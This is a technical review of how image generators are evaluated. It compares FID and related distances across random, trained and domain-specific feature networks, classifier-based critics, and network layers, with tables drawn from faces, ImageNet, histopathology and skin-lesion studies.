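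| Network | Weak colour change | 75% of images replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, trained | 17.29 | 89.63 | 0.2 |
| SwAV, trained | 6.62 | 17.50 | 0.4 |
| Inception, random (× 10¹⁴) | 469.89 | 20.86 | 23 |
| VGG, random | 4.14 | 0.20 | 21 |
| Swin, random | 436.09 | 32.77 | 13 |
| ViT, random | 220.25 | 19.90 | 11 |

With all four random networks, a slight change of colour scores at least 11 times worse than replacing most of the photographs. Lee and colleagues note that random features rank noise, blur and colour changes in the order in which people notice them, while the trained networks are oversensitive to faint noise. This favours random networks for judging low-level damage, but the ratios in the table rule them out for measuring the distance between sets of photographs.

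The random networks still ranked real generators much as the trained ones did. Lee and colleagues compared five pairs of models on ImageNet, faces and Pokémon cartoons, and all six networks gave the same ranking for four of the pairs. The exception was BigGAN against ADM-U, a diffusion model, where both trained networks ranked ADM-U higher and all four random ones ranked BigGAN higher. The study has no human ratings to show which ranking is right, and even the trained Inception ranked BigGAN higher when Lee and colleagues replaced FID with KID.

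Some of the agreement was easy to reach. On one pair, the trained Inception gave FIDs of 72.10 and 4.18, a gap that almost any measure should detect. The study does not include a distance computed on raw pixels, so it can't show that random features do better than pixels.

Random features have further weaknesses:

- Scores from untrained convolutional networks depend heavily on the random draw. Over five draws, the untrained Inception gave StyleGAN a distance of 4.62 with a standard deviation of 3.76. The transformers were much steadier, and no draw reversed the order of the models that Lee and colleagues checked.
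- The distances fluctuated when Lee and colleagues added flawed images to a real set a few at a time, so small differences between generators are risky to interpret.
- KID on the untrained Inception was almost the same for every generator of photographs, around $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and it ranked a model with an FID of 46.23 ahead of one with 8.91. The probable cause is that the network's outputs are so tiny that the constant 1 in KID's kernel swamps them.

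### Critics trained on the two sets

Another way to avoid outside data is to train a network on the very images under comparison. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, proposed this for GANs:

1. Label the real images 0 and the generated ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two kinds apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test images.

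If the two sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test images. With 10,000 test images that is half a percentage point, so an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level. The 1-NN test is the simplest case and requires no training.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the difference between a classifier's accuracy and 50% is an MMD whose kernel compares images only by which of the two labels the classifier gives them. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to an MMD of 0.4. A critic can therefore be seen as a feature extractor with a single output, chosen to separate the two sets being compared. Liu and colleagues point out that features borrowed from another task work only if they happen to capture the difference between the sets,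 which is hard to know beforehand.

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch separated ImageNet photographs from the output of U-ViT-H/2, a diffusion model with an FID of 2.29, with 99.95% accuracy. When both sets came from the same generator, the classifiers scored between 50.1% and 50.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Simple classifiers on frozen features from two networks pretrained without labels reached 91.65% and 77.38% on the U-ViT images, so those features had lost some of the difference or made it harder to use.

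In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to simplify real and generated images so that they could not be told apart. They shrank, blurred and cropped real and generated faces and trained new classifiers each time. With StyleGAN2 faces shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the best classifier was right 86.2% of the time. At 4 by 4 pixels, it was right 58.4% of the time. Accuracy was still 78.3% when they reduced each face to the positions of 68 landmarks, so the faults are not confined to fine texture. The generators they tested all date from 2023 or earlier.

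This sensitivity makes critics good at detecting generated images but awkward for scoring generators. Rafi and colleagues also trained classifiers that could separate real handwritten digits from copies with blur or noise too faint to see, with over 90% accuracy. A critic may respond to unimportant changes like these, though a pretrained network may miss important ones. Accuracy also can't rank generators if the critic detects all of them almost perfectly. Rafi and colleagues suggest ranking generators by how much simplification it takes before a critic can't detect them, but this needs far more computation than FID.

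Im and colleagues had more success using critics to rank generators. For each generator, they trained a new critic with one of the objectives used to train GANs and took the value of that objective on test images as the score. Five volunteers compared pairs of 100-image sets from GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and chose the more realistic set in each pair. Scores from the critic that estimates a Wasserstein distance matched their choices on 128 of 131 pairs, and scores from a critic with a least-squares objective matched on 122. The Inception Score matched on 113, and MMD with a fixed kernel on 109.

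But critics trained on small samples can give different rankings from those trained on large ones. Im and colleagues trained critics on 300 bedroom photographs and again on 90,000. The least-squares critics agreed 88% of the time and the Wasserstein critics only 55%, barely better than chance. The Wasserstein critic, which matched the volunteers best, therefore depended most on having enough data. They retrained every critic 10 times. A critic with the original GAN objective was too unstable to use beyond handwritten digits.

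The architecture of the critic matters too. You et al. tested three classifiers on telling ImageNet photographs from images generated by EDM2-XXL, a large diffusion model, and their accuracies were 99.73%, 95.15% and 86.44%. A low accuracy may only mean that the classifier is poor. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends checking the classifier by giving each generated sample the weight $C(x)/(1 - C(x))$, where $C(x)$ is the classifier's output, the probability that $x$ is real. If the classifier is well trained, the weighted samples should match the real data on any single quantity, so a mismatch means the classifier is unreliable.

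Even if the best possible classifier is only 50% accurate at telling generated images from real ones, that doesn't prove the generator is good, because a generator that returned its training images almost unchanged could produce the same result. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) found that a critic's score can penalise such copying, but only with a large sample from the generator.

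### The shares of dimension, structure and training

Using fewer numbers per image makes a score easier to estimate but does not by itself make it agree better with what people see. Multiplying the pixels by a random matrix to reduce each image to 512 numbers approximately preserves the distances between images, so a shifted copy of a striped image would still be further from the original than a flat grey image. Among the untrained networks of Lee and colleagues, moving from a ViT with 192 outputs to a larger one with 768 raised BigGAN's distance from 0.62 to 3.14 and ADM-U's from 1.61 to 6.61, but BigGAN's remained lower.

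Network structure can in principle account for the tolerance of small shifts, since the stripe example needs no training. It seems to contribute less to the agreement with human judgement. In the 2018 study of image patches by Zhang, Isola and colleagues, the untrained network improved on pixel distance by only about a fifth as much as the best trained network did. Structure could contribute more for FID, which pools features over the whole image.

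Training accounts for most of the rest of the advantage, especially the sensitivity to what a picture shows. Only the trained networks scored replacing most of a set of photographs as worse than slightly changing their colour. This is evidence for learned features, although the test images were photographs, like the networks' training data.

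## How well learned features work on images unlike their training data

Evaluators often use Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, to score generators of faces, bedrooms or medical images. These images can differ from the training photographs in subject, as portraits do, or in kind, as microscope images of stained tissue do. Researchers have often tested learned features on new subjects, but only recently on new kinds of images. Most of these studies compare one trained network with another, so they can show which transfers better but not whether either works better than raw pixels.

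### Early replacements for Inception

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran Inception on 5,000 bird photographs from CIFAR-10. The most frequent label was "fox squirrel", at 10.1%, and the next four were bird species that together covered 22.7%. The labels for the dog photographs were just as scattered across breeds. The researchers argued that ImageNet features suit such images badly, because telling a Japanese spaniel from an English foxhound doesn't help on a dataset that labels both "dog".

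This objection is stronger against the Inception Score, which uses the categories, than against FID, which uses the pooled feature vector. Two birds can get different labels and still be close together in feature space. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, so the squirrel labels may be due more to low resolution than to unfamiliar subjects.

Their remedy was to train a new network on each dataset, a classifier where labels exist and an autoencoder where they don't, and to compute the Fréchet distance separately for each category. For one GAN trained on handwritten digits, the distance was 78.0 for the digit 1 and 299.0 for the digit 2. Separate distances are useful, although 1s vary less than 2s and would probably get a smaller distance from an equally good generator. But when the network is trained on the evaluated dataset, as Horak and colleagues' clothing classifier was, the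 question of whether its features transfer to unfamiliar kinds of images doesn't arise.

In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's CLIP, a general-purpose network trained more broadly, on 400 million captioned images. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of real photographs of wild animals and picked the least probable images under it from 10,000 generated by a GAN. Many of the outliers found with CLIP features were visibly malformed, while most of those found with Inception features looked like ordinary animals. They saw the same pattern on other collections, but they judged a small number of pictures by eye and had no outside raters.

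The second test checked the Gaussian assumption behind the Fréchet distance by projecting the features onto 1,000 random directions, running a normality test on each projection and averaging the p-values.

| Images | Mean p-value, CLIP | Mean p-value, Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 0.016 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹² |
| Dogs | 0.189 | 1 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Celebrity faces | 0.067 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| ImageNet | 0.093 | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

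If the features were Gaussian, the p-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. CLIP's features therefore aren't Gaussian either, though they are much closer than Inception's. Inception's features also fail the test on ImageNet itself, so unfamiliar images can't be the main cause. A likelier cause is that the features are never negative.

To check Inception-based scores against a known answer, Betzalel and colleagues also drew 100,000 images from Image-GPT, a model that gives an exact probability for every image. They trained other models on these images and ranked them by their true Kullback–Leibler divergence. FID put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order as the divergence, and KID about 89%. Although the images resembled ImageNet, Inception's training data, FID still varied widely between models that were almost equally good.

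### Nine networks against human judgement

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest comparison of evaluation measures with human judgement up to that time. They computed 17 measures on the output of 41 generators (13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, nine for Flickr faces and eight for bedrooms), most of them with nine different networks.

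The study had 1,036 paid participants, who gave more than 207,000 answers. Each participant judged one generator, with at least 25 participants per generator. They saw images one at a time, half of them real, and said whether each was real or generated. They judged 40 practice images and then 200 test images, and saw the correct answer after every response. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a perfect generator would reach 50%.

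FID often disagreed with participants' judgments of which images were real. On bedrooms, Projected GAN and the diffusion model ADM had nearly the same FID, 2.23 and 2.20, but participants were wrong 14.2% of the time with Projected GAN and 38.7% with ADM. FD-DINOv2 was 636 for Projected GAN and 60 for ADM. Projected GAN, like Projected FastGAN, trains against an ImageNet network, and FID also uses one, so Projected GAN's good FID is suspect.

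The figures below are correlations between the human error rates and the FID and FD-DINOv2 values that Stein and colleagues published for each generator. Lower distances should go with higher error rates, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Images | Generators | FID | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| Flickr faces | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

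FID does well on CIFAR-10, where the generators range from very poor to nearly perfect. On ImageNet its correlation has the wrong sign, even though Inception was trained on ImageNet. This is largely because of DiT, a diffusion model, which was sampled with strong guidance that makes images more typical of their category but less varied. Participants found these images the most convincing, but their FID was the worst, at 17.24. Without DiT, the FID correlation is about zero and the FD-DINOv2 correlation is −0.75, so Inception's weakness is not limited to unfamiliar subjects.

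On faces, neither FID's correlation nor FD-DINOv2's is statistically significant, since with only nine generators a correlation must be beyond about −0.67 to be significant. FID's correlation of −0.60 also depends on one very poor generator, Efficient-vdVAE. Without it, the correlations are −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for FD-DINOv2.

Stein and colleagues found large differences among the other networks too.

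| Network | Training images | Training task | Agreement of its Fréchet distance with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Sort into 1,000 categories | Strong only on CIFAR-10 |
| ConvNeXt | Larger ImageNet, more categories | Sort into categories | Poor |
| SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | Give crops of one image the same cluster | Relatively poor |
| SimCLRv2 | ImageNet, no labels | Match heavily altered copies of an image | Poor |
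| MAE | ImageNet, no labels | Redraw hidden patches | Much better than Inception |
| CLIP (large) | Captioned web images | Match images with captions | Much better than Inception |
| DINOv2 | 142 million varied images, no labels | Match crops and predict hidden patches | Much better than Inception |
| DreamSim | Three networks, adjusted on human similarity judgements | Agree with people on pairs | Much better, except on ImageNet |

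SwAV, SimCLRv2 and MAE all learned from ImageNet without labels, but only MAE agreed well with human judgments. Broad training data is evidently not essential for such agreement. MAE is trained to reconstruct missing parts of an image, so it can't discard texture and fine detail as freely as a network trained to ignore them. But MAE is a large vision transformer, while SwAV and SimCLRv2 are convolutional networks, so the training task may not explain the whole difference.

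On features from the same network, the Fréchet distance, a version of it extrapolated to infinitely many images, and the kernel distance (KID's formula applied to any network's features) ranked the generators almost identically. An approximate sliced Wasserstein distance, which needs fewer images, agreed poorly with people's judgments. Formulas did disagree on the same features in Horak and colleagues' experiments with staged damage to faces, but that damage was much less natural than these generators' mistakes.

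A Fréchet distance reflects variety as well as realism, while the human error rate measures only realism. A generator that makes convincing but repetitive images could therefore rightly get a poor FID. Stein and colleagues tested this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains. For 100 images from one ImageNet category, the Vendi scores computed with DINOv2 features were 15.9 for the training photographs, 14.2 for DiT and 5.6 for the strongly guided DiT. This loss of variety explains why the guided version has the worse FD-DINOv2, 99.2 against 79.4, despite its more convincing images. It doesn't explain FID's errors in general, because GigaGAN was further from the training photographs in variety than most diffusion models and still had a better FID than most of them.

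The researchers also checked whether participants had mistaken rare real images for generated ones, which would have penalised varied generators. On ImageNet and faces, an image's rarity was unrelated to how often people called it fake. On bedrooms, a small correlation disappeared after the researchers removed the 6% of real images that people most often called fake, some of which were computer-rendered scenes.

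### Which parts of an image count

To see which parts of an image affect the Fréchet distance, Stein and colleagues computed it between 50,000 real images and 49,999 others, added one more image and traced the change in distance to regions of that image. With Inception features, the regions that mattered on faces were usually outside the face. On bedrooms, they were concentrated on a single object, generally the one that matched Inception's top category. Results were similar for ConvNeXt, a newer classifier with more categories. With CLIP, the regions were concentrated on eyes, lips and beds, and with DINOv2 they covered the main objects and the general layout.

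These heatmaps help to explain the correlations but are weaker evidence than the human data. They are individual examples, and Stein and colleagues reversed the colours for four networks because the reversed maps seemed to make more sense. The stronger objection is that DINOv2 may succeed on bedrooms because its training data included similar images, not because it can handle new kinds of image. It was trained on 142 million images, some from standard datasets and some from the internet, which probably included many faces and rooms. MAE was trained only on ImageNet, so it is better evidence of real transfer.

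### Later checks on DINOv2

Later support for DINOv2 has been mixed. In *Anomaly Score* (2023), the Fréchet distance correlated with human error rates over a selection of generators at −0.71 on Inception features and −0.54 on DINOv2 features. The paper still used DINOv2 for its main comparisons, because Inception performs poorly on ImageNet generators. Inception also has the stronger correlation on faces in the table above, though not by a reliable margin.

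*GICDM* (2026) repeated the comparison for a measure of realism based on nearest neighbours, using DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. On faces, the correlation with human error rates was again not significant for either network. DINOv3 has more hubness, where a few images are among the nearest neighbours of many others. Correcting for hubness improved the agreement on the other datasets, more for DINOv3 than for DINOv2.

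*GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for choosing DINOv2. Several recent ImageNet generators have a lower FID than held-out real photographs do, so FID can no longer show whether they are improving. On FD-DINOv2, every generator evaluated in the paper was still further from the training set than real photographs were. The paper introduces a collection of about 100 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia and uses FD-DINOv2 as the main score for generators trained on it.

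FD-DINOv2 also depends on the version of DINOv2. The network comes in four sizes, each with or without registers, which are extra vectors that reduce unusually large values in its feature maps. Registers consistently lowered the distance for the three smaller sizes, because the feature values covered a much narrower range, but they made little difference at the largest size. An FD-DINOv2 value is therefore hard to interpret if the paper reporting it doesn't name the version.

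Rankings changed less than the scale did. Across the eight versions, the average correlation between any two was 0.847, measured on five generators and ImageNet's validation photographs. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.795 for the five generators. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of

$$\frac{8 \times 0.795 - 1}{8 - 1} \approx 0.77$$

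between two versions. In a list of five, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8, so a typical pair of versions disagrees slightly more than that. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call the agreement strong, and it is good enough to separate a poor generator from a good one. It isn't good enough to settle a close contest. They haven't tested which version agrees best with people. Stein and colleagues had found that the smallest DINOv2 agreed less well than the larger three.

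### Faces changed one attribute at a time

The weak correlations on faces raise the question of which facial attributes each feature space responds to. *F?D* (Kabra and Balakrishnan, 2023) tested this with pairs of faces that differ in one attribute. Kabra and Balakrishnan used image-editing tools to change one of 12 attributes at a time in 1,427 generated faces that had light skin, short hair and no hat, glasses or make-up. They then built sets of 1,000 faces, varying the share of changed faces from 0 to 100%, and computed the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces.

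A case with one feature shows how an attribute gets its weight. Suppose that a hat moves the feature from 0 to $a$, that nobody in the first set wears a hat, and that a share $p$ of the second set does. The second set then has mean $pa$ and variance $p(1-p)a^2$, while the first has neither, so

$$\mathrm{FD} = p^2a^2 + p(1-p)a^2 = pa^2 .$$

The distance grows in proportion to the share of hats and to the square of the network's response to them. If a hat moves the features three times as far as a frown does, a surplus of hats adds nine times as much to the distance as an equal surplus of frowns.

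Three of the feature spaces were learned from general images. Inception and SwAV, both trained on ImageNet, were most sensitive to hats and barely sensitive to wrinkles, face shape or frowning. SwAV had this bias even though it was trained without category labels. CLIP was sensitive to every attribute tested.

The other three feature spaces came from networks trained on faces. All were sensitive to skin tone, but they differed on hair length in ways that match their training. FairFace, which was trained to classify race, age and gender, was strongly sensitive to hair length. A face-recognition network, which has to identify the same person with different haircuts, was not, and neither was a version of SwAV trained on Flickr faces.

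The comparison was repeated on real faces with one region blurred at a time. Blurring the eyes barely affected Inception or SwAV. FairFace and the face version of SwAV also missed blur limited to the eyes, nose or mouth, while the recognition network was most affected by blurring the nose. A network trained on the right kind of image can therefore still miss important faults.

The choice of feature space changed one important ranking of real generators. The table gives the Fréchet distances for four generators of Flickr faces, with scales that differ between columns.

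| Generator | Inception | CLIP | FairFace | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (GAN) | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 17.8 |
| LDM (diffusion model) | 10.0 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| EG3D (3D-aware GAN) | 16.5 | 7.0 | 34.2 | 162.0 |
| NVAE (autoencoder) | 35.9 | 9.7 | 56.9 | 44.1 |

StyleGAN2 scores better than LDM in every space except the recognition space, where LDM is clearly better. Kabra and Balakrishnan suggest that LDM produces a wider range of identities. The human study fits this to some extent, since people who judge single faces for realism can't notice that a generator keeps producing similar people. Its participants were wrong 21.5% of the time with a version of StyleGAN2 and 18.6% with LDM, a difference within the margin of error, while FD-DINOv2 strongly favoured LDM, at 227 against 515 for StyleGAN2.

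The experiment shows what each space emphasises but not which emphasis is correct, because it does not establish how much weight a hat should have. The pairs are also imperfect. Adding glasses tended to add wrinkles, because the editing tool had learned that older people wear glasses more often. The six networks differ in structure and number of features as well as in training, although Kabra and Balakrishnan think training matters most.

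### Tissue under the microscope

Images of stained tissue differ from ImageNet much more than images of faces do. Evaluators in pathology usually replace Inception with a network trained on tissue images, assuming its score will be more meaningful. Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *HistoFID*, using Inception and five pathology networks on about 500,000 image tiles from 2,119 slides of breast tissue.

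They first split real tiles from one collection into two halves of 25,000 each and computed the distance between them, which should be near zero. This floor ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, depending on the network. Dividing every other distance by the network's own floor made the results more comparable across networks, much as the FD ratio does. When they compared their own tiles with a public collection, this division reduced the coefficient of variation across networks from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the floor hardly helped, because it didn't remove the differences in feature scale between networks.

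| Network | Floor | Ratio for the public collection | Ratio for PixCell-256 | Ratio for CytoSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 16.3 | 1.96 | 2.14 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 | 2.52 | 1.42 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 | 1.59 | 1.44 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 | 1.65 | 1.49 |

Bhat and colleagues call the first three networks sensitive and the last three invariant, because the last three register a much smaller difference between the two collections. The ratio itself may produce part of this split. They write the expected estimate from $N$ images per set as the true distance $\mathrm{FD}_\infty$ plus an error $c/N$, where $c$ depends on the network. For two halves of one collection the true distance is about zero, so the floor is roughly $c/N$, and

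$$\text{ratio} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\infty + c/N}{c/N} = 1 + \frac{N\,\mathrm{FD}_\infty}{c} .$$

The ratio therefore grows with the number of images. On this approximation, CONCH's 17.4 would become about 34 with 50,000 images per set. A network with a large $c$ also gets a low ratio, even if it detects the difference well. Rescaling the features changes $c$ and $\mathrm{FD}_\infty$ by the same factor, but spreading their variance over more directions raises $c$. The three "invariant" networks also have the three highest floors. Ratios can be compared across networks only to a limited extent, and only at a fixed sample size.

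The last two columns compare two generators of tissue images. CytoSyn wins on all five pathology networks, both sensitive and invariant, and PixCell-256 wins only on Inception. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the winner depends on whether the network is sensitive or invariant. CytoSyn's lead is large on CONCH but almost nothing on Phikon-v2. The comparison was also not quite fair, because PixCell-256 was guided by the features of other tissue images, while CytoSyn generated its tiles without such guidance.

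The networks trained on tissue still responded weakly to some changes that matter in pathology. Bhat and colleagues altered tiles in 25 ways and rescaled each network's responses so that the most disruptive change scored 1. A strong blur scored 0.42 on Inception but 0.03 to 0.13 on four of the pathology networks. Blur can hide details that a pathologist needs, so this weak response is worrying in a network used to score images.

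Two pathologists, who didn't know how any image had been altered, ranked versions of the same tissue image by similarity to a reference. The versions differed in stain, focus or compression. The rank correlation between their ordering and the feature distances was 0.96 for Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 and 0.95 for Inception, so Inception did about as well as the networks trained on tissue. But graded damage is an easy test, since heavier damage moves an image further from the reference in almost any space. For compression, the feature distances also followed SSIM, a hand-designed similarity measure, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, and Bhat and colleagues concluded that feature distance adds little to pixel measures in that case. They didn't ask the pathologists to judge generated tissue, which the generator scores are meant to evaluate.

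### Whether a score predicts usefulness

Generated medical images are often used to train classifiers, so a score for the images can be checked against the classifier's results. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, made this check for seven kinds of skin lesion, the rarest of which had only 92 real training images. They trained EDM2, a diffusion model, on 8,012 real images and generated 275,472 more at four stages of its training and four guidance strengths.

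Sixteen measures then competed, from pixel-level ones such as peak signal-to-noise ratio to CLIP similarity, KID and FID:

1. Each measure on its own selected a training set from the generated images.
2. A classifier learned from that set.
3. They compared its results for each kind of lesion with those of an identical classifier trained on a random selection of the same size.

No measure was best for every kind of lesion. Selecting with FID on Inception features produced the best classifier for vascular lesions but had no measurable advantage over random selection for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth. FID also gave its best score to the generator setting whose images were closest to the training photographs, which is a privacy risk when those photographs come from patients.

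They then combined the measures, weighting each by how well it had worked for each kind of lesion, and removed images too similar to real ones. The main accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives extra weight to missed cases. On a held-out test set, the combined method raised it by 0.014 to 0.016 over selection by FID and by about 0.03 over random selection. These gains are small and didn't appear with a second classifier, ResNet-50, so a score's usefulness depends on both the lesion and the classifier trained on the images.

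Networks trained on medical images may not be better than ImageNet networks for comparing medical images. Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Woodland and colleagues in which features from ImageNet networks ranked generators of medical images more consistently with expert judgement than features from medical networks did. They also cite a 2025 study by Luschi and colleagues that found no significant relationship between LPIPS, the calibrated distance on network features, and 17 dermatologists' ability to spot generated melanomas, though it used only 25 generated images.

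### Pixels as a baseline

None of these studies ranks generators by the same distance on both raw pixels and features and then compares the two rankings with human judgments. Stein and colleagues came closest. They used pixel distance to look for copied training images, and they computed the Vendi score on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The score was 1.09 effectively different images per category for the training photographs, DiT and the strongly guided DiT, so it did not reflect the loss of variety measured with DINOv2 features. The similarity measure may be partly responsible. It compares the directions of two vectors, and most images point in roughly the same direction because pixel values are never negative.

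MAE's Vendi scores were almost as flat, at 1.10, 1.08 and 1.07, and its estimates of variety within categories correlated strongly with those computed from pixels. Yet the Fréchet distance on MAE features agreed with people's judgments far better than FID did. A feature space can behave like pixels in some respects and still be useful for ranking generators, so it would have been informative to test a Fréchet distance on shrunken pixels alongside the nine networks.

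For faces and bedrooms, the evidence best supports using a large network trained without category labels on varied images, though on faces even DINOv2's scores don't reliably track human judgement. For tissue and skin images, the evidence doesn't favour a network trained on the same kind of image over a general one. The wavelet distance's results on crop fields and satellite images come closest to a baseline without learned features for unusual images, but there is no clear human judgement to check them against.

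## How the choice of layer changes the score

An evaluator has to choose a layer as well as a network. Most published scores use the last layer or, like FID, the one just before the category scores. Stein and colleagues found large differences between networks, but changing the layer within one network can also change how far a generator seems to be from the real images, and sometimes which of two generators looks better.

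### What a convolutional network keeps at each depth

Each filter in a convolutional network takes input from only a small window of the layer below it. Stacking layers widens the area of the image that affects each value, and pooling shrinks the grid of positions, so earlier layers respond to texture and later ones to objects. Common FID software can extract features from Inception-v3 at four points, each with a different number of channels (learned patterns).

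| Reading point | Channels | Grid before averaging | Values before averaging | Part of the picture behind one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling layer | 64 | 73 × 73 | 341,056 | 15 × 15 pixels |
| Second pooling layer | 192 | 35 × 35 | 235,200 | 31 × 31 pixels |
| Layer before the auxiliary classifier | 768 | 17 × 17 | 221,952 | Up to the whole picture |
| Last pooling layer (used for FID) | 2,048 | 8 × 8 | 131,072 | Up to the whole picture |

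At the first layer where features can be taken, the grid has more values than the 268,203 in the input picture. Most of the information is lost afterwards, when the software averages each channel over all positions, leaving 64 numbers that don't record where anything was in the picture.

Suppose someone cuts a portrait into 16 tiles and shuffles them. About 73% of the 15 by 15 windows lie entirely inside one tile, so the 64 early averages change only because of the windows that cross a seam. The 2,048 late features should change far more, because they respond to how the parts of a face fit together. A generator that drew perfect skin and hair in the wrong places could therefore score well on the early features and badly on the late ones, while one that drew well-formed faces with smeared skin could do the opposite. *TRIG*, a score for texture, uses a GAN discriminator trained on texture photographs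 and leaves out its two deepest blocks to avoid this sensitivity to arrangement.

The rule that early layers hold the texture is only approximate. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) compared texture descriptions from five layers of each network on 5,640 photographs in 47 texture categories. In VGG-19, the categories were most distinct in the last three of the five layers. Recognizing textures that people have names for seems to require more context than a 15-pixel window provides.

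### Why depth matters less in vision transformers

Every layer of a vision transformer lets each patch draw on all the others, so information about the whole picture is available from the first layer. Every layer also outputs the same number of values per patch and adds its result to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. In *Gram-MMD*, Napolitano and Nguyen (2026) cite a 2021 study that found transformer layers more alike than the layers of convolutional networks, and they conclude that the best layer has to be found by trial for each network.

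The layers are not interchangeable. *M3-Score* uses a transformer trained on radiology images, with 12 blocks of 384 values each. It measures fidelity at block 12, memorisation at block 9 and coverage at block 4. The researchers fixed these depths in advance, then tested others on brain scans. When they replaced up to half of the generated scans with near-copies of real ones, every block recovered the share of copies. When they removed 80% of the generated scans, coverage fell at every block, by 0.376 at the first, 0.232 at the fourth and 0.038 at the tenth and eleventh. Coverage can't fall by more than its starting value, so the small drops may only mean that the late blocks counted few real scans as covered to begin with.

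*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) compared the layers of VGG-19 with those of the transformers CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, which generates images. For pictures of objects and complex textures, neighbouring layers formed well-structured groups in all four networks. For simple textures, the networks tended to rely on their first layers. Depth therefore matters in transformers too, at least for some kinds of image.

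### Scores from different layers have different units

The Fréchet distance grows with the number of features as well as with the size of their values. Suppose a layer has $d$ independent features, each with standard deviation $s$ in both sets, and the generator's mean is off by a tenth of $s$ on every feature. Then

$$\mathrm{FD} = d \times (0.1s)^2 = 0.01\,d\,s^2 .$$

With $s = 1$, this is 0.64 for 64 features and 20.48 for 2,048. With $s = 0.1$, it is 0.20 for 2,048 features. The generator's error relative to the natural spread is the same in all three cases.

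Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, measured this effect on three GANs trained on ImageNet. The table gives the GANs' Fréchet distances at four depths of ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, and the ratio between the worst and best GANs' distances.

| Depth | BigGAN | BigGAN-deep | StyleGAN-XL | BigGAN ÷ StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
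| 1 (shallow) | 2.64 | 2.56 | 0.58 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 40.20 | 32.32 | 11.84 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 687.40 | 364.95 | 264.87 | 2.6 |
| 4 (deep) | 140.04 | 102.26 | 19.22 | 7.3 |

StyleGAN-XL's distance at depth 3 is nearly twice BigGAN's at depth 4, although StyleGAN-XL scores better at both depths. A plain average over the four depths would mostly reflect depth 3, which accounts for 79% of BigGAN's total. The ratio in the last column doesn't depend on the units, and by that measure the choice of layer can make StyleGAN-XL's advantage look almost three times as large.

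The GANs ranked in the same order at all four depths, and also at the four depths of RepVGG, another convolutional classifier. The order also matched the judgments of a hundred people, who accepted 53% of BigGAN's images as photorealistic, 55% of BigGAN-deep's and 67% of StyleGAN-XL's. But the published FIDs of the three GANs were far apart, at 8.70, 6.02 and 1.81, so the choice of layer could still change the order of models with closer scores.

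The study offers little evidence that distances depend less on depth in transformers. On ViT, a transformer trained on labels, BigGAN's distance was 7.3 times StyleGAN-XL's at the second depth and 3.5 times at the fourth. The results for two other transformers are hard to use, because the final-layer distances in the table for MoCo match those listed for CLIP in the main results.

### Putting layers on a common scale

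Computing an FD ratio separately for each layer cancels the units, as it does between networks. In *AdvFD* (2026), the distances for real ImageNet validation images range from 0.04 on MAE to 56.87 on ConvNeXt, a factor of about 1,400.

Rescaling the feature vectors can make kernel distances from different layers easier to compare. The vectors in *M3-Score* have lengths of roughly 100 to 300, depending on the block, so MMD values from different blocks would otherwise be incomparable. *M3-Score* therefore scales every vector to length 1, which also discards any information in the vector's length.

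Yang and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which has a fixed range. Let $K$ hold the similarity of every pair of $n$ real images and $L$ the similarity of every pair of $n$ generated images, and let $H$ be the matrix that subtracts the average. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{Tr}(LHLH)}} .$$

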